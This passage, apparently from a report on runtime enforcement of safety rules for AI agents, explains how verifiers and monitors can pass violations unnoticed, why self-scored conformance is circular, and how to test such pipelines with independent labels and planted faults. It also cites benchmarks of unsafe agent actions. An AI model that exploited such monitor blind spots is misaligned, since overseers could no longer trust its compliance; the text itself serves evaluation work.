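Later stages can also reveal earlier mistakes. In the farm-robot tests, one request was for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings in total or two for each tree. The model that wrote the first formula misread the request, then corrected its interpretation after the arbiter rejected the example runs generated from that formula.

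A failed check shows that a plan and a rule conflict, but not which one is wrong. When a plan to cancel a business-class booking violates a rule that lacks the business-class exception, someone at the airline can see from the counterexample that the rule needs correcting. An automatic system that always treats the plan as the error would instead change the plan, which was correct. Keeping the rule unchanged during retries has the same drawback, because the restriction that stops the model from weakening a good rule also stops it from correcting a bad one. The airline could avoid both problems by letting the model dispute a rule and having a person decide.

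In Sion and April's experiment, a dispute over failing tests revealed a defect in the software that ran them. When a test failed, the builder received the failing case and could reject it if it contradicted the specification. In one run, Claude replied that the tests were failing because the surrounding software had called them without their arguments. Claude was right, and this defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests the researchers had counted as invalid. The tests from the two-phase check in a new session had originally blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. That fell to 8 runs when the affected tests were run properly, and to 2 after the researchers removed the remaining invalid tests.

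Examining a verifier can reveal defects that its verdicts don't show. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes tests of agents that rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in the verifier. One rule gave full marks for passing at least 90% of cases, so a submission with 13 circuit designs could get full marks even though the verifier had proved one of them wrong.

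In another case, four programs agreed on a number that differed from the reference answer. The reference was right, and the mismatch arose because the programs and the reference calculation handled a self-crossing shape differently. Changing the reference to match the majority would have added an error.

Tool results can expose a false assumption that a plan verifier had to make. Suppose the contract for Hours-Diff guarantees that a booking's age is never negative, but the tool returns −3 hours for a new booking. This violation may mean that the booking time and the current time are in different time zones. The same mistake could make bookings in other conversations look recent when they are more than 24 hours old. The tool would return a plausible positive age for those bookings, so the contract would still hold.

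Departures from a verified plan can also help show whether the plan or the agents are at fault. If a monitor records that agents often leave the plan to look up a second reservation, the plan probably lacks a branch for customers with two reservations. A developer can add the branch and verify the plan again. If agents leave the plan at many unrelated points, the agents are more likely to be at fault.

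All these corrections start with a visible disagreement, and a rule that is too permissive may never produce one. So an airline that changes its rules only after a check fails or a customer complains will remove false blocks but leave false passes in place.

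## Testing the finished pipeline

The airline won't find its false passes with a test that scores the agent by the pipeline's own rules, because the evaluator will accept whatever the monitor accepted. Measured conformance will be close to 100% even if the rules match the policy badly.

He and colleagues scored Soteria with the same formulas it enforced (24 for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon). They used these formulas to score the four alternatives too, so any alternative that enforced a slightly different reading of the policy would have been at a disadvantage. Because the researchers also corrected formulas while auditing the results, the test tasks helped to shape the rules. A fairer test would use tasks that nobody had looked at while writing or correcting the rules.

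Hong and colleagues' medical rules had the same problem. Mondl and colleagues point out that the 0% violation result holds "by construction". On tasks designed to provoke violations, their wider rule set flagged 85.7% of the runs guarded by Hong and colleagues' rules. Some of the wider rules are stricter than the policy, so 85.7% isn't the true violation rate either.

### Labels from outside the pipeline

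An evaluator can avoid circular scoring by taking the safety labels from a source that doesn't depend on the enforced rules, such as the final state of the database. If Soteria let an insured passenger cancel because she had changed her mind, its formula would accept the cancellation, but the database would differ from the benchmark's answer key. Soteria's figures for completed tasks are therefore partly independent of its rules, although its conformance figures aren't.

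The final state doesn't show whether the agent skipped a check along the way. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models that plan a household robot's actions against safety conditions that applied either during a task or at its end. One version of the open-weight model Qwen3-VL met 74% of the conditions at the end but only 9% of those during the task, so an evaluator who looked only at final states would have missed most of its violations.

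Expert review can find these if the reviewer knows the policy and reads the trace without seeing the pipeline's verdict. The sample has to include runs that the pipeline passed. Suppose the pipeline flagged 50 of the airline's 1,000 runs. Experts read all 50 and a random 150 of the other 950, and find three violations among the 150. That suggests about 19 false passes in the 950, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 54.

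Checking thousands of runs takes less work with a second, separately written rule set. Its author formalizes the policy without seeing the first set of formulas, and a person settles any run on which the two sets disagree. The two sets may still share an error if both authors misread the same unclear clause.

Published studies have used several kinds of label:

| Study | How the researchers identified violations | Reported result |
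|---|---|---|
| Soteria | With the formulas it enforced | 100% conformance |
| Hong and colleagues' medical rules | With the 23 rules they enforced | No violations |
| *The Verifier Tax* | With a separate program that looked for three kinds of violation | SSR of 0% to 5.3% |
| ContrAgent, on recorded runs | With labels that didn't come from its contracts | 75% of unsafe runs caught |
| VIGIL | With labels based on events in the trace | 95.8% of violations caught |

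Both perfect results come from circular tests, and Agent-C's may too. Independent labels can also be wrong, as some in *The Verifier Tax* may have been.

### Safety and completion in the same run

BeSafe-Bench reports whether each run was both safe and successful. Its 1,312 tasks are for agents that browse websites, operate an Android phone, plan for a household robot or control a robot arm. Li, Lin and colleagues took ordinary tasks from existing simulators and had a language model add a risk to each, such as leaking confidential data. The user never intends harm. The table shows the share of tasks with each outcome for five of the 13 agents.

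| Agent and setting | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Failed safely | Failed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, websites | 9.6% | 14.9% | 15.4% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4 (2023 version), phone | 19.2% | 7.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5, phone | 17.3% | 6.7% | 50.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5, household planning | 24.8% | 41.0% | 5.6% | 28.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, robot arm | 35.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% | 25.4% |

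No agent completed more than 35.2% of its tasks safely. GPT-4 avoided violations on 79% of phone tasks, but it also failed most of those tasks and rarely got far enough to do any damage.

BeSafe-Bench tested agents without an enforcement pipeline, so its results show how much unsafe behavior a pipeline would have to prevent, but not how well it would do so. The models are also old. GPT-5 created the tasks, helped judge the runs and was one of the agents tested, so the same mistakes could appear in all three roles. The four outcome percentages printed for another robot-arm model, OpenVLA, add up to 130%, so at least one is wrong.

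*SafeMind* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 5,558 samples and an agent with a safeguard, SafeMindAgent, which checks the task, the plan and the actions against a store of safety knowledge. In one group of tasks, the instruction is harmless but a picture shows a danger, such as a cat inside the microwave that the agent has to turn on. For this group, *SafeMind* reports how often agents avoided the hazard and how often they also completed the task. All four agents below used GPT-4o.

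| Agent | Avoided the hazard | Avoided it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 19.1% | 18.2% |
| ReAct, which reasons before each action | 42.2% | 20.2% |
| Plan-and-Act, which separates planning from action | 40.3% | 26.1% |
| SafeMindAgent | 72.8% | 59.8% |

ReAct avoided more than twice as many hazards as GPT-4o alone but completed hardly any more tasks safely. SafeMindAgent improved both figures, so a safeguard can prevent violations without leaving those tasks unfinished.

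The size of the improvement is less certain. GPT-4 judged written lists of actions, and no robot carried them out. The researchers built SafeMindAgent's store of knowledge from 300 of the benchmark's tasks and tested it on the rest, which probably contained similar dangers. SafeMindAgent's average scores, 71.9% for safety and 93.8% for success, can't be combined into an SSR because, for two of the four kinds of task, the safety score comes from hazardous samples and the success score from harmless ones.

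### Replacing one stage at a time

If the SSR is 50%, the airline knows that half of its tasks fail, but not which stage to repair. Many studies add a system's parts one at a time and record the change. With a basic plan, GPT-5.4-mini's safe success on airline tasks was 44%. It rose to 46% when He and colleagues added verification, then to 50% with sub-plans and 60% with the monitor. These figures measure what each part contributed on top of the earlier ones, but not how much safe success is still lost because a part works badly.

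To measure that loss, the airline can replace each stage with a version it trusts:

1. Run the real pipeline on a fixed set of tasks and calculate SSR from independent labels.
2. Replace the formal rule with one that policy staff have validated, and leave everything else alone.
3. Restore the original rule, but have an exact program apply it using correct values for every predicate. In a simulator, the tester controls the database and can supply these values.
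4. Restore the original check, and have a person who knows the policy choose the agent's next steps after each block.
5. Use all three trusted versions together.

If a person judges each action against the written policy in step 3, the test replaces the rule as well as the check, so it will overstate the loss from checking.

Here is an invented example with 100 tasks:

| What prevents safe success | Tasks |
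|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| The rule only | 12 |
| The check only | 5 |
| The recovery only | 8 |
| The rule and the recovery | 7 |
| The rule and the check | 2 |
| The agent itself, even with all three stages trusted | 16 |

The tester can't see these causes directly but can measure their effects. The real pipeline has an SSR of 50%, compared with 84% for the fully trusted one.

| Stage | SSR if only this stage is trusted | Gain from 50% | SSR if only this stage is the real one | Loss from 84% |
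|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 62% | 12 points | 63% | 21 points |
| Check | 55% | 5 points | 77% | 7 points |
| Recovery | 58% | 8 points | 69% | 15 points |

The three separate gains add up to 25 points, but replacing everything at once gains 34. The other nine points come from tasks with two faults, which succeed only if the airline repairs both. Repairing the rule therefore gains between 12 and 21 points, depending on what else the airline repairs. The remaining 16 tasks require a better agent.

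Because agents vary from run to run, the tester should also run the unchanged pipeline more than once. If its SSR differs by five points between those runs, a five-point gain from a better check may be due to chance.

### Planting faults

A tester can also insert a known fault and see which stage detects it. The table gives the expected results for an airline whose plan verifier and monitor use the same formula.

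| Planted fault | Plan verifier | Monitor | Independent evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan has no flown-status check | Rejects the plan | Blocks the cancellation | The trace has no check |
| The rule has no matching reservation number | Passes | Passes | An expert sees different numbers in the trace |
| No-Flown returns "true" for a passenger who is in the air | Passes, because no tool has run | Passes | Departure records contradict the result |
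| The rule has no exception for business class | Rejects a correct plan | Blocks a permitted cancellation | The final database still contains the booking |

A fault stays hidden unless a task triggers it, which is probably why Agent-C's faulty drafted rules scored as well as the handwritten ones. So for each planted fault, the airline needs at least one task where the faulty and correct versions should give different results.

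The tester should also plant faults in the labelling, for example by giving reviewers 20 traces with known violations. If the reviewers find only 16, they probably miss some real violations too. A high detection rate for planted faults is still limited evidence, because people plant only the faults they can think of.

### What finding no violations means

Even with reliable labels, a test that finds no violations can't show that the true rate is zero. If each of $n$ independent tasks has probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

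$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Tasks without a violation | Highest rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 50, the number of airline tasks in Soteria's test | 5.8% |
| 114, the number of shop tasks | 2.6% |
| 207, the total including Toolathlon | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a rate of 1.4%, an airline with 100,000 cancellation requests a year would have about 1,400 violations. The 1.4% limit assumes that the test tasks resemble the airline's real requests. An airline that considers only the 50 airline tasks relevant should use a limit of 5.8% instead.

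These limits don't apply to Soteria's score, because its labels were almost certain to produce a zero. They would apply if experts had read the runs and found no violations. If those experts noticed only 80% of violations, the limit for 207 tasks would rise to 1.8%.

Some tasks may give the agent no opportunity to break a rule. If only 40 of the 207 tasks gave it one, the result would be compatible with violations on up to 7.2% of those tasks.

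Repeating the same tasks adds less than testing new ones. Suppose the airline runs 207 tasks five times each, for a total of 1,035 runs. If $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same task, the runs are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. With no correlation, the limit falls to 0.3%. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,035 runs are worth about 345 tasks and the limit is 0.9%. If every run of a task has the same result, the limit stays at 1.4%. A repeat varies the agent's choices but leaves the customer's circumstances the same, so if no task includes a passenger halfway through her trip, repeating the set will never test that case.

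### How strong the published evidence is

In their systematic review, Dantas and colleagues searched six databases from 20 to 29 May 2026 with eight search strings, screened 71 records, read 47 in full and included 38 studies. They then rated the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine for judging how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one.

Seven claims received the lowest rating, Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the claims that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance and that translation into PDDL is correct 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. No claim received the highest rating. Two were rated Moderate, but neither shows that a pipeline makes an agent safe. One is that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and the other is that models write LTL with correct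 syntax more than 90% of the time.

These ratings may be too high. Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High, whereas observational studies start at Low under GRADE's guidelines. Their review advises stricter readers to lower each rating by one level, but Low is two levels below High, so starting at Low would put all nine claims at Very Low. For one of those claims, that enforcement reduces SSR, the review cites only *The Verifier Tax*, in which SSR didn't fall.

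The review's coverage is also limited. One person selected the studies, without registering the protocol in advance, and didn't keep the individual screening records. Three of the researchers screened a repeated search in September, and their agreement was good (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). All three accepted 20 papers that had existed before the original search, but that search had found only half of them. All three also accepted one newer paper and rejected three of the review's papers as outside its scope.

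Dantas and colleagues propose reporting three test results together: the share of safety rules that the formal language can express, SSR, and the delay that checking adds. None of the 38 studies reports all three consistently on the same tasks. There is also no known 2026 study that measures specification, verification and enforcement separately within one pipeline.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a system for in-car assistants that combines the stages. It compiles a written policy into rules once, checks each draft response against live tool results and the state that the draft's changes would produce, and sends back the exact tool calls that are missing. The researchers tuned its revision loop for the chance of succeeding on every one of several attempts. That score measures the whole system, so an evaluator would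 still need to replace stages or plant faults to find out which part to repair.
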